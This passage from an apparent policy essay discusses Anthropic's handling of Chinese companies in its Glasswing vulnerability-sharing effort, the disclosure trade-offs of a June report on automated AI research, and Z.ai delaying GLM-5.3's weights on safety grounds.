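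Anthropic could hardly have reduced Chinese fears by admitting Chinese companies to Glasswing. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cybersecurity at ETH Zurich, points out that Chinese law makes researchers report the flaws they find to security agencies, which can use them to break into other countries' systems. Sharing unfixed flaws might therefore have helped Chinese spies. This severe form of the transparency-security trade-off largely disappears once a fix is available. Anthropic could have promised to tell Chinese users of affected software about each fix as soon as it was ready. It could also have left out the sentence about a decisive lead, which did not help defenders.

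The June report is harder to defend on these grounds, because nobody can install a fix against faster AI research. It is valuable because it warns governments and the public while they still have time to act. Its figures also showed rivals how far Anthropic had automated its work, but Luo's speech in March suggests that at least one Chinese laboratory was already moving toward similar automation.

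One Chinese developer, Z.ai, seems to have copied some of Anthropic's caution as well as its ambitions. In August it delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that, as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. Z.ai may have been following Anthropic's example, or it may have been anticipating the limits it had discussed with the Commerce Ministry that summer.
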